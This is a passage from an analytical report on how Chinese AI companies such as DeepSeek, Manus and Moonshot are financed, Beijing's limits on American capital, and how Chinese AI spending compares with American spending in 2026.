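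Computing power required much more money. *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (Li and Wen, 2026) reports that Liang said in May that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones, even if it spent all 50 billion yuan. Li and Wen confirmed the transcript with firms that had invested. Liang estimated that training alone would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Divided among them, 50 billion yuan comes to 1 million yuan, or almost $150,000, per chip. American laboratories probably pay less, so Liang must have been allowing for research and for running the model afterwards, or for the higher prices that Chinese buyers pay for restricted chips.

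This seems to contradict what Liang said in 2024, but both statements can be true if by 2026 DeepSeek could get more chips at a high price, by renting them abroad or buying them from middlemen. In that case, the shortage makes each chip more expensive, so money matters more than it would in a free market. The Information reported that DeepSeek doubled its target for the second round partly because prices for Nvidia's best chips were rising. The chip controls may therefore have made DeepSeek more dependent on investors, though Chinese investors were willing to fund it.

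High-Flyer could not have covered this. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that its funds had gained 57% on average in 2025, and cited an estimate that the firm might have earned more than $700 million. DeepSeek's first round brought in more than ten times that amount.

The second round looks more like a choice than a necessity. Liang had told investors in May that annual revenue of $1 billion would cover all of DeepSeek's costs, according to the summary that accompanies Huxiu's copy of the transcript. China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) reports that revenue had reached that rate by September. So DeepSeek could perhaps have supported itself at its existing size. It raised more to grow, and Liang reportedly hoped to spend the money within half a year.

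According to The Information, DeepSeek also raised its target to prepare for a possible AI bubble. If investors might lose interest in a year or two, it makes sense to take their money now. Money held in reserve is not yet speeding up DeepSeek's research, so losing part of it would do little immediate harm. Money also cannot fully solve the chip shortage. Liang told the investors that Chinese AI chips would soon be perfectly usable, but factories could not make enough of them.

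### Could other founders do the same?

DeepSeek is strong evidence that a Chinese company can build a leading model without American investors. It had none when it trained V3 and R1, and it learned what it needed from its own experiments, public research and perhaps the outputs of American models. By Liang's account, it was still 12 to 18 months behind American laboratories in 2026, but he blamed this on a shortage of computing power. An American fund could not have supplied restricted chips to DeepSeek in China.

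DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence about other Chinese AI laboratories. Liang had a profitable hedge fund, 10,000 advanced chips bought before the export controls, and no outside shareholders asking for a product. A researcher with equally good ideas and no fortune would have had to look for money in 2023, when dollar funds were leaving and yuan funds wanted safer investments. One success shows that a laboratory can do without American capital, but it doesn't show how many others failed that year for lack of a backer.

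DeepSeek also benefited from timing, because in 2023 and 2024 one rich founder could pay for a laboratory close to the frontier. By 2026 even Liang's 20 billion yuan made up only about an eighth of what DeepSeek raised in two rounds. The next founder who wants to compete at that level will need outside investors much earlier, before having a famous model to attract them. DeepSeek raised its billions from Chinese investors only after R1 had made it one of the best-known AI companies in the world.

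## Manus and Moonshot: two start-ups and Beijing's limits on US capital

DeepSeek chose its own investors, but in 2026 the Chinese government began restricting that choice for other AI start-ups. Manus, which makes AI agents, took American venture money in 2025, moved to Singapore and sold itself to Meta. The government then ordered Meta to undo the purchase. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi language models, stayed in Beijing, and regulators reportedly told it not to accept American money without their approval.

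### How Manus left China

Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). In March 2025 it launched Manus, an agent that uses a language model to carry out whole tasks, such as researching a question online and writing up the answer. Butterfly Effect built its agents on models that other companies had trained, so it needed far less money and computing power than a model developer like DeepSeek.

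In April 2025 Butterfly Effect raised $75 million at a valuation of $500 million. ifeng's *一觉醒来，Manus要被国内大佬买回来了* (2026) reports that Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture firm, led the round, with HongShan, ZhenFund and Tencent also investing. Together the four investors bought 15% of the company. They did not disclose how much each paid, so Benchmark's contribution is known only to be less than $75 million.

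The US outbound investment rules were only a few months old, and by May the Treasury Department was examining Benchmark's investment in Manus. According to Rhodium Group, Treasury struggled to justify its review after Manus reincorporated in Singapore. Manus closed its Chinese offices and laid off employees that summer. Reincorporating in Singapore let its parent company get around the US restrictions, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

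This order of events suggests, but does not prove, that Manus left partly because it was hard to take American money in China. Manus also had commercial reasons to leave. It sold subscriptions for $20 to $200 a month, and a company seeking customers worldwide may prefer Singapore regardless of who owns its shares.

The move succeeded at first. By December 2025 Manus had annualized revenue of about $100 million, and Meta bought it for about $2 billion. At that price, the 15% stake that cost $75 million in April was worth about $300 million.

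### How Beijing undid the sale

China's commerce ministry began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus in January 2026. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, prohibited the investment and told the parties to cancel it. Manus was legally a Singapore company by then, and Meta had owned it for four months. But Beijing had barred Manus's founders from leaving China, which probably gave the order much of its force.

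Meta complied in stages. In June it cut Manus off from its data systems and told its staff to phase the product out (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). Stan also reported that the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. About a week later, The Information reported a larger plan, in which Manus's early Chinese backers would pay the $2 billion Meta had paid.

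According to ifeng, HongShan and ZhenFund had already passed their profits from the sale on to their limited partners. They planned to pay Meta with newly raised money instead of asking for those profits back. Benchmark did not take part, so the Chinese investors would end up with larger stakes than before. By August Tencent was reportedly in talks to become the largest shareholder, though without control, according to now Finance's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*.

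Manus told some users that it would delete data they had generated since 29 December, the date of Meta's purchase. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports that by early September it was operating independently again under its original founders. On 8 October Butterfly Effect announced that it had raised more than $500 million. Boyu Capital, a Chinese private equity firm, and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent, HongShan and ZhenFund invested again, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026).

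The new round was nearly seven times as large as the one Benchmark had led, and the Chinese investors also had to fund the buy-back. By that measure the replacement rate was far above 1. But Benchmark invested a month after Manus launched its product, when the company was much riskier, while the investors who replaced it were backing a proven business. Three of them had also joined the 2025 round, so they might have covered Benchmark's part even then.

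The price that investors put on each dollar of revenue changed a good deal over the year.

| Date | Event | Company value | Annualized revenue | Value divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Meta's purchase | About $2 billion | $100 million | 20 |
| June 2026 | Planned buy-back | About $2 billion | $400–500 million | 4–5 |
| October 2026 | New funding round | $4 billion (reported target) | About $500 million (in June) | 8 |

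If the buy-back went ahead at the planned price, Beijing's order gave the Chinese investors a bargain at Meta's expense. The October figure is less certain, because Manus did not disclose its valuation. China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026) reports that the company had earlier hoped for a valuation of $4 billion. Even at that valuation, investors would have paid less than half as much per dollar of revenue as Meta did.

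Factors other than the loss of American buyers explain some of the difference. Meta was paying for full control, and a company's value often grows more slowly than its revenue as it gets larger. Manus also had a new competitor in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that quickly became popular. Still, Chinese founders can no longer count on selling to a large American technology company. This leaves early investors with one fewer way to cash out, which may make them less willing to invest.

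### Where Manus is now

Manus is now partly back in China. It plans to hire there and abroad, and it has considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, which would prepare it for a listing in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's source said the listing process would not begin before 2027. In August, now Finance cited a Financial Times report that Beijing planned to lift the founders' travel ban and that the chief executive, Xiao Hong, had told staff he would soon return to Singapore. Regulators had told Manus that its operations would not be affected once it separated from Meta.

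Manus's technology went back with the founders, and the company has since released Cue, an app that gives agents their own phone numbers and digital wallets. Meta lost access to Manus's systems when the deal was cancelled, but its engineers had about five months to study them, and they still have the knowledge they gained.

Manus's revenue grew four- or fivefold in the six months after Benchmark sold its shares. This is only weak evidence that Benchmark's advice wasn't essential, because Meta owned Manus during that period and may have helped it more than any venture investor could have. It is therefore hard to judge from this case how much Benchmark's intangible benefits were worth.

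### The reported guidance to refuse American money

Three days before the Manus order, Bloomberg reported that the NDRC and other agencies had told several private technology companies to reject capital "of US origin" unless the government explicitly approved it. Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026) describes this as part of Beijing's response to Meta's purchase. The companies included Moonshot and another AI start-up, StepFun, according to a Reuters summary in The Standard. Regulators also told ByteDance not to let existing shareholders sell their shares to American investors without clearance.

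According to The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms*, Reuters could not immediately verify the report and no Chinese official confirmed it. The evidence for the guidance comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Their account fits what Beijing did to Manus the following week, but it doesn't make clear whether regulators care about the original source of the money or only the investor's nationality. If the source matters, they could object to a Chinese dollar fund with American pension funds among its limited partners. Otherwise, HongShan could invest as before.

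Beijing's guidance may have changed little for the leading model developers, because US outbound investment rules were already an obstacle for American funds that wanted to invest in Moonshot.

### China's new rules on technology and people

Beijing has been more open about controlling what leaves the country. On 1 June 2026 China's cabinet published a regulation on outbound investment, which took effect a month later. It covers Chinese investment abroad rather than American investment in China. But when Chinese founders move a start-up to Singapore, they typically set up a foreign company and transfer technology and staff to it, and the regulation could apply to each step.

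The regulation defines outbound investment broadly to include financing, guarantees, the acquisition of control and indirect ownership structures, according to China Briefing's *China's New ODI Regulation* (2026). Regulators used to concentrate on approving an investment at the start, but they can now intervene at any point in its life. A founder who received approval to open a Singapore subsidiary could face questions again when the subsidiary took over the company's main product.

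The rules also forbid companies from passing on restricted technology by training people abroad or posting staff there, according to a summary by China Money Network. Christopher Beddor of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics said the rules were aimed mainly at Chinese companies and investors that might move sensitive technology out of Beijing's control. Cheng (2026) connects the rules with the Manus case in *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block*.

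Chinese analysts quoted by the state-run Global Times described the regulation differently. They said it protects investors' rights as well as setting out their duties (Ma, 2026, *China's new regulation on outbound investment takes effect*). It also allows the government to investigate barriers that Chinese investors face abroad. Both descriptions can be accurate, since China invested $128.62 billion abroad in the first nine months of 2026 and very little of that can have involved AI start-ups.

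The NDRC followed with revised measures that replaced rules from 2017 and took effect on 1 December. The new measures affirm the role of individual residents as investors alongside companies and change how investors report large reinvestments overseas, according to Xinhua's *China issues revised administrative measures for outbound investment* (2026).

Since 15 September 2026 China has also been able to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken its technology trade rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that the consultancy Trivium saw this as another sign of how serious China is about keeping technical knowledge at home. China's internet regulator said the rules were aimed at people involved in illegal activities, not at ordinary travellers. But *Beijing further tightens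 exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reports that Beijing had already stopped senior AI engineers from travelling abroad because it feared Western companies would poach them.

### Moonshot's fundraising after the guidance

Yang Zhilin, a former Tsinghua professor who had worked at Meta and Google, founded Moonshot in early 2023, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI* (2026). Any American know-how the company started with came from his career rather than from a shareholder. Its main backers before the guidance were Chinese, including Alibaba, Tencent, HongShan and IDG Capital, so it had little American money to lose, apart from any that came through dollar funds run by Chinese managers.

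In June 2026, less than two months after Bloomberg's report, Moonshot was seeking up to $2 billion at a valuation of $30 billion. It was the company's third funding round in six months, during which its valuation had risen sevenfold (Dina, 2026, *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months*). On 17 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, and technology shares fell in response. Moonshot later published the model's weights, so anyone could download and run it.

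The round closed that month at $3.5 billion, well above the $1 billion to $2 billion that Moonshot had first wanted. *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) reports that the deal valued the company at $35 billion. (The $45.2 billion in the title is in Singapore dollars.) Moonshot immediately began looking for more money at a valuation of $50 billion, and expected that round to be its last before a Hong Kong listing.

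None of this suggests that the guidance delayed Moonshot's fundraising, and the price doesn't suggest that it worsened the terms. The new investors received 10% of the company for $3.5 billion. At Moonshot's earlier valuation of $20 billion, the same sum would have bought them about 15%. Moonshot had annual recurring revenue of $300 million in June, according to 中财网's *Moonshot AI完成35亿融资 估值飙至350亿美元* (2026), so the investors valued it at about 117 times revenue, while Meta paid 20 times revenue for Manus. K3 can explain only part of the higher price, because Moonshot was already seeking a $30 billion valuation before it released the model.

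American bidders might have pushed the price even higher. But if they had raised it by 10%, Moonshot would have sold 9.1% of its shares instead of 10% for the same $3.5 billion. The existing shareholders would have kept slightly more of the company, but the research budget would have been the same.

The price would not reflect some concessions Moonshot might have made to investors, such as a veto over important decisions or the right to sell their shares back. Moonshot did not comment on the July round, and the people who described it were not named. Not all the buyers are known, so Beijing may even have approved some American money.

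K3's success is weaker evidence about the guidance than it looks, because Moonshot released the model about three months after Bloomberg's report and had probably planned and financed much of the work before then. K3 shows that a company with mostly Chinese backers can get close to the American frontier. However, a White House official accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips, and Anthropic has accused the company of distilling its models. If these accusations are true, Moonshot still depended on American technology.

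The guidance could do more harm to a start-up with few interested investors than to Moonshot, which was offered more money than it had asked for and could easily turn some down. A young company whose only willing backer was American would have to wait for permission from the NDRC and might run out of money first. Bloomberg's report named only well-known companies, and it is uncertain whether regulators treat smaller ones the same way.

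### Does Beijing think it can do without the money?

Beijing may have told companies to refuse American capital because it thinks China no longer needs it. The timing of the instruction supports this explanation. DeepSeek opened its first outside funding round in the same month as Bloomberg's report and completed it without any known American investor. Moonshot's valuation was also climbing, with mostly Chinese backers. Officials therefore had good reason to expect that the leading companies could raise Chinese capital.

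But the Chinese government has restricted valuable investment before, when its crackdown on internet companies seriously damaged start-up funding. Its willingness to turn money away therefore does not show that the money is worthless. Beijing also seems to think China still needs foreign capital. The state-run China Daily reported favourably on new dollar funds in July 2025, and the 2026 guidance still allows American investments that the government approves.

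Beijing also would not have restricted US capital just because it thought the money was unnecessary. Officials must have seen some harm in accepting it. The instruction to ByteDance restricted share sales by existing shareholders. Those sales bring the company no money, so Beijing was controlling who owned ByteDance.

Retaliation is another possible motive. The Next Web calls the Chinese guidance a mirror image of the US outbound investment rules and links its timing to an American announcement about distillation two days earlier. That link is doubtful, since Bloomberg said regulators had been contacting companies for weeks. Retaliation for the older US investment rules is more plausible, but if that were Beijing's only motive, it would have gained little by banning investments that Washington had already largely restricted.

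### Does American capital draw companies out of China?

The Manus case better explains what worried Beijing. A Chinese start-up takes American money, which makes it a problem for US regulators as long as it remains Chinese. It then moves abroad, and an American technology company buys it, along with its staff and product. Officials who expected other founders to follow Manus would want to control American investment at the start, because stopping a sale later is much harder.

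Beijing's other measures fit this explanation well. Its outbound investment regulation covers the transfer of technology and staff, and its border rules can stop people who break technology export rules from leaving the country. Another company that left, the deepfake start-up Surreal, took money from Sequoia's Chinese arm before moving to Los Angeles as HeyGen, but that does not mean the investor persuaded it to go.

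Many other companies with American investors, including SMIC, AMEC, Megvii and ByteDance, kept their headquarters in China. But before the United States restricted these investments, founders could take American money without leaving. Manus moved when American money had become hard for a Chinese AI company to accept but was still fairly easy for a Singaporean one. So Manus may have moved less because of American capital itself than because the rules restricted it only for companies in China.

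If so, the United States could keep more Chinese talent in China by closing that gap. Treasury's October 2026 proposal would close it in many cases, since it would also cover a company abroad if a Chinese citizen can direct its management. Founders would have less reason to move to Singapore if they could not get American money there either. Supporters of restriction usually count the help American investors give Chinese companies, but they should weigh it against the companies those investors would have drawn out of China.

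Even a few departures could outweigh the help that American investors give. Suppose that losing those investors slows each Chinese start-up by 3%, the value of k in the earlier example, and that all the start-ups matter equally to Chinese AI. If American investment would have led more than 3% of them to leave for good, China makes more progress with the restriction than without it. The departure of one leading company could matter more than that of many ordinary ones.

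The calculation overstates China's loss when a company leaves, because it treats the loss as complete. Manus laid off Chinese staff when it moved, and they could take what they had learned to other companies in China. Its Chinese investors made large profits from the sale to Meta and could put their share of the money into new start-ups.

Beijing's own controls also limit the effect of American policy. After the Manus order, a founder who hopes to move abroad and sell to an American company has to worry about the NDRC whether or not Treasury allows the first investment. Many AI researchers would leave for a job rather than for venture capital, and an investment ban does not stop American companies from hiring them. The engineers whom Beijing reportedly kept from travelling might have left for such jobs.

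Washington restricts American investment in Chinese AI because it thinks the money strengthens the industry, while Beijing seems to fear that the money could weaken it. Both may be right, but about different stages of a company's life. An American investor probably helps most when a start-up is new. The risk that the company will leave China is greatest once it has something a foreign buyer wants, and Manus went from the first stage to the second in about eight months.

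## How much money Chinese AI companies have compared with American ones

Chinese companies will spend about $139 billion on AI data centres and chips in 2026, according to Rhodium Group's September report, *Examining China's AI Financing*. That is twice what they spent in 2025, but about a sixth of what American companies are spending. Losing American investors could hurt Chinese companies a good deal if money is now their main constraint, but much less if chips still are.

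### Spending on data centres and chips

Rhodium surveyed the cloud companies Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, as well as Huawei, three state-owned phone companies, the model developers Zhipu and MiniMax, and four data-centre operators. It expects AI capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) to rise by 103% this year to 932 billion yuan. ByteDance's plans contribute more to the increase than any other company's.

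Rhodium forecasts "over 1.2 trillion yuan ($193 billion)" for 2027. The dollar figure is the more precise one. Rhodium's figures for 2026 imply an exchange rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar. At that rate, 1.2 trillion yuan is only $179 billion, but Rhodium's forecast growth of 39% gives 1.295 trillion yuan, or $193 billion.

Rhodium estimates that American companies will invest around $800 billion in data centres this year, which puts China at 17% of the American level. Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms' AI spending to trail US peers* (2026) reports similar figures from the credit-rating agency Moody's, which expects China's leading technology companies to spend $140 billion to $165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027, and the six largest American cloud companies to spend over $785 billion in 2026. China seems to be catching up in relative terms. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the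 Bank of Finland, cites an earlier Rhodium estimate that American companies invested about ten times as much as Chinese ones in 2025.

The gap in data-centre capacity is smaller than the gap in dollars, partly because land and construction are cheaper in China. At the end of 2025 China had 28 gigawatts of capacity and the United States had 52. But these figures cover every kind of data centre, and companies can train fewer models in a data centre with weaker chips.

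### Profits and loans

The large Chinese companies pay for much of their AI investment with profits from shopping, entertainment and advertising. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had 170 billion yuan left over in 2025 after paying for their investments, but were 16 billion yuan short in the first half of 2026. The money left over at five of the largest American companies also fell, from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026.

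The Chinese companies' older businesses are also under pressure. Chinese households have become more careful with money. According to Huxiu's summary of the Rhodium report, *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见……* (2026), 57% of the cloud companies' revenue in 2025 depended on domestic consumption. Profit at Alibaba's shopping business fell 44% in its latest financial year, mainly because of a price war with JD.com and Meituan.

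American companies have made up for lower cash flow by borrowing. The same five raised a net $163 billion in debt in the first half of 2026, mostly through long-term bonds. Chinese companies issue few bonds, although Tencent recently sold about $4.7 billion worth. They prefer bank loans, because loans require less public disclosure and banks readily accept data centres as security. In September ByteDance reportedly borrowed $29.6 billion from about 30 banks outside mainland China.

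These loans are cheap. Tencent's long-term yuan loans had a median interest rate of 2.8% in 2025, compared with an average of about 4.4% on the big American cloud companies' long-term bonds. Chinese companies' lower debt may also help them if the AI boom ends. Cytera (2026) argues in *The AI Financial Fault Line* that China's way of paying for AI may survive a downturn better than America's.

Smaller companies take more risk. More than half of the new computing centres in China in the first half of 2026 involved finance leasing, in which a leasing company buys the equipment and the operator pays for it in instalments. When one operator in Sichuan went bankrupt, 15 leasing companies lost money. The chips they could repossess are poor collateral because they lose value quickly and unpredictably.

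### Share sales and listings

Independent model developers have no older business to fund them and little collateral for bank loans, so they sell shares. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised a combined 9 billion yuan from private investors in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026, they raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) from private investors and the stock market.

MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026, a day after Zhipu, and its shares more than doubled on their first day. By August MiniMax was worth about $15 billion and preparing a second listing, according to Huxiu. Herald Economy's *中 AI 기업들, 자금 조달 총력전…美 격차 좁히기* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that at least six Chinese model developers plan to list by the end of 2027. Baidu is trying to list its AI chip business separately.

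In August even Alibaba turned to shareholders for money, announcing a sale of new shares worth HK$80 billion ($10.2 billion), its first since it listed in Hong Kong. It spent 67.7 billion yuan (about $10 billion) on capital expenditure in the second quarter, so the sale would pay for roughly three months of investment at that rate.

A developer that depends on selling shares has a harder time raising money when share prices fall. The STAR 50, an index of technology companies listed in Shanghai, has fallen by 43% since late July, according to *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026), an article based on New York Times reporting. A company worth $50 billion can raise $5 billion by selling a 10% stake, but if its value fell by 43%, it would have to sell 17.5%. Investors are still funding the sector, though. DeepSeek closed its second funding round in November, well after the fall began.

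### Venture capital and the state

The gap between the two countries is widest in private investment. Private investors put $12.4 billion into Chinese AI companies in 2025 and $285.9 billion into American ones, 23 times as much. American capital expenditure is only about six times China's, because the largest Chinese companies don't rely on venture capital. The shortage of private money therefore mainly affects start-ups.

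Chinese AI companies attracted more funding in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Draws More Funding in Six Months Than All of 2025*. One investor quoted in the article described companies pursuing two or three funding rounds at once, although little about their businesses had changed. American start-ups are still far better funded. Yap puts first-quarter venture investment across all industries at $267 billion in the United States and $20 billion in China.

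The Chinese state invests more in AI hardware than in models. Since 2023, government funds and investment companies have supplied 47% of the equity investment in AI chips and servers, and banks, mostly state-owned, have supplied another 14%. Private investors have supplied most of the money for model developers and AI applications. Rhodium expects the state to keep focusing on chips even if state spending rises, and therefore doubts that public money would replace the stock market in funding model developers.

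Beijing could afford to do more. According to Huxiu's summary of the report, AI will make up only 1.5% to 2% of China's total investment in 2027. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for more capital for start-ups and long-term technology projects, and state financial institutions then promised to hold their shares in listed AI companies for longer. That may support share prices, but it gives the companies no new money.

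### Revenue of the leading developers

Rhodium estimates that Chinese AI models bring in about $10.7 billion a year, less than 8% of this year's capital expenditure. OpenAI and Anthropic together bring in about ten times as much.

| Developer | Annualized revenue ($ billion) | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65 | 21 |
| OpenAI | 40 | 34 |
| ByteDance | 4 | – |
| Alibaba | 2.4 | – |
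| Moonshot | 1 | 50 |
| MiniMax | 0.8 | – |
| DeepSeek | 0.5 | 163 |

Some of these figures are out of date. DeepSeek's revenue reportedly doubled to about $1 billion by September, and OpenAI's reached about $50 billion by the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (2026). ByteDance's and Alibaba's totals cover only their models, not the advertising and cloud services that AI helps them sell.

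Low prices explain much of the difference in revenue. The research firm Artificial Analysis estimates that most leading Chinese models cost between $0.04 and $0.50 for a standard task, while the best Claude models cost $2 to $4. Several Chinese developers also give their models away for anyone to run, which makes it hard to charge for them. Most raised prices this year, but gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service) still fell from 41% in 2025 to 26% in the first half of 2026 at Zhipu, and from 25% to 18% at MiniMax.

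American developers can raise far more from investors as well. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, according to Global Neighbours' *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever*. Political Wire's *China's AI Ambitions Are Running Into a Money Problem* (2026), quoting the New York Times, reports that Anthropic raised more than $80 billion in its November share offering. The four Chinese developers had raised $27 billion by August, and Zhipu's September financing and DeepSeek's second round added at most about $21 billion, bringing the total to less than half of OpenAI's March round.

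But the valuations in the table don't suggest that investors are reluctant, since they value Chinese developers at a higher multiple of revenue than OpenAI or Anthropic. Chinese developers can therefore raise a lot for their size, and they raise less in total mainly because their businesses are so much smaller. This could change quickly, since a valuation of 163 times revenue depends on investors expecting very fast growth.

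### How far behind Chinese models are

The best Chinese models are about four months behind the best American ones, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that Yap cites. At the start of 2026 the lag was seven months. Epoch AI compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, and this can stand in for a comparison of the two countries because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

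Other measures show a larger gap. In July 2026 British and American government institutes tested how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 could hack (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for leading American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models did so six or seven times. In 41 tests using recent software flaws, K3 never gained full control, while the best closed models did in about 20. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the gap would have been somewhat smaller for ordinary users.

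Liang Wenfeng estimates that China's AI industry as a whole is 6 to 18 months behind that of the United States (Li 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). Another Rhodium report, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues 2026), gives some support to his view that the main cause is a lack of computing power. It rates China as level with the United States and its allies in AI models, but well behind in chips and cloud computing.

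Chinese AI companies lag American ones by months, which is a small gap given that they spend a sixth as much. It costs less to follow other companies than to lead, as DeepSeek found when it built on published American research. Data centres also spend much of their time answering users' questions, and American companies have more paying users. A Chinese company could therefore have far less computing power in total and still have enough to train a competitive model.

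Competing with less money may be getting harder as models grow. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and ByteDance is reportedly considering models of 5 to 10 trillion. Moonshot's researchers wrote in their technical report on K3 that neglecting the scale of initial training was an important reason they had fallen further behind. They narrowed the gap by training a much larger model, which takes more chips and money.

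### What American venture capital could add

American venture investment in China peaked at $14.4 billion in 2018, by Rhodium's count. If American funds invested that much every year in Chinese AI alone, without displacing any Chinese investment, and the companies spent it all on data centres and chips, it would close 2.2% of this year's gap between American and Chinese capital expenditure. That gap is about $661 billion ($800 billion minus $139 billion). Chinese spending would rise by about 10%, from 17% of the American level to 19%.

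Most of those assumptions are generous. In 2018 American funds invested in every kind of Chinese start-up, and only 166 of the 814 deals that Navas and Gao counted were in AI. If AI received the same share of the money as of the deals, it would get about $2.9 billion a year, enough to close 0.4% of the gap.

The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of the delay. If American investors supplied $14.4 billion, their share of the total (s) would be 9.4%. If they left, nobody replaced their money, and each 1% fall in funding slowed progress by 0.5%, progress would slow by 4.7%, adding about 17 days to a year's work. If other investors replaced 80% of the money, the delay would be three or four days. With the more realistic figure of $2.9 billion, the delay would be under four days even if nobody replaced the money. None of these estimates includes the effect of losing American investors' advice.

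American funds might invest more than the $14.4 billion they invested in 2018 if both governments let them, since the AI industry has grown so much. That amount is 5% of what private investors put into American AI companies in 2025. But even doubling the 2018 amount would close only 4% of the spending gap.

The money would matter more to start-ups. The same $14.4 billion is more than all private investment in Chinese AI companies in 2025, a lean year, so American funds could have more than doubled the total. Even $2.9 billion would have increased it by almost a quarter. The money would have mattered less in 2026, when DeepSeek and Moonshot could turn investors away. American venture capital could still determine whether a particular start-up survives, but it is too small to change how many data centres China builds.

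### American money that still arrives

The exemption for publicly traded shares still lets Americans buy new shares in most listed Chinese AI companies. If Americans bought 30% of Alibaba's HK$80 billion offering, for example, they would provide about $3.1 billion. That is slightly more than the $2.9 billion a year that American venture funds might invest in Chinese AI at the 2018 rate. Nobody has published how much Americans invest in these offerings. Companies can also exclude American buyers, as SenseTime did in 2021.

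As more developers go public, the exemption will cover more of the industry. As a private company, Moonshot reportedly had to refuse American money unless Beijing approved it, but it is preparing to list in Hong Kong, where Americans could buy its shares. Even when Americans buy from another shareholder, their demand can raise the price at which the company later sells new shares.

Chinese AI companies also get money from American customers, which an investment ban does not cover. Moonshot has earned more than half of its revenue abroad since late 2025, and MiniMax earned 61% of its revenue abroad in the first half of 2026. Not all of their foreign customers are American, but Moonshot is negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earn from offering its K3 model on their cloud services.

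### Are Chinese developers short of money or of chips?

Tencent is the best evidence that a shortage of chips, rather than money, limited Chinese AI companies in 2025. Rhodium reports that Tencent's capital expenditure fell that year because it had trouble obtaining AI chips, while Alibaba could design its own and had better access to data centres abroad. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu still had 170 billion yuan left over between them, so another billion dollars from an American investor would not have got Tencent any more chips.

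Chips then became easier to get. SMIC produced more of them, and in August Nvidia began shipping its H200, which Chinese companies may buy with American approval. Tencent's capital expenditure in the second quarter was 176% higher than a year earlier. Across the sector, AI capital expenditure is set to grow by 103% in 2026, up from 33% in 2025. Companies that had been short of money could not have increased their spending so quickly.

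Dina (2026) writes in *China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days* that Chinese AI is "not short of cash", and ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes funding arriving faster than the industry can absorb it. American pressure may even be bringing in more money. DeepSeek reportedly decided to raise outside funding after seeing Anthropic's Mythos model, because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, thought that matching the model would take much more data and computing power.

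Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, told the New York Times that financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" than chips in the long run. Within half a year, the three big cloud companies have gone from having spare cash to running short, just as they became able to buy more chips. If the supply of chips keeps growing, the companies will need more money each year to buy them. Their customers don't yet pay enough to cover this, and the companies may not be able to raise the rest on the stock market.

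Liang's statement that DeepSeek can't afford to train the largest models seems to support Wright, though Liang was asking investors for money at the time. A company with more money can outbid its competitors for scarce chips, but if the supply is fixed, those competitors get fewer. More money can therefore help one developer a lot while doing little for the country as a whole.

Chinese companies could get more computing power by legally renting Nvidia's best chips in foreign data centres. In July, some were raising money to reserve that computing power before Washington restricted it. The Commerce Department imposed restrictions in November. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that data centres abroad will need licences to provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. They have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or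 cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule.

The business apparently disrupted by the chip rule equals about 9% of this year's Chinese capital expenditure, and almost as much as American venture funds invested in China in their best year. The comparison is loose, because the business may cover several years and some of it may still go ahead. Even so, the rule seems to have disrupted nearly as much activity within weeks as a complete end to American venture investment could in a year. Tencent and Alibaba both warned in November that the new restrictions would slow their AI growth.

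The rule also makes Wright's prediction less likely to come true soon, because companies that cannot rent foreign chips have fewer ways to buy computing power. Large companies are unlikely to run out of money first. Moody's expects their cash reserves to cover the higher spending for a year or two without seriously weakening their credit. Independent developers are at greater risk, since a long slump in share prices could leave them unable to pay even for the chips they can get.

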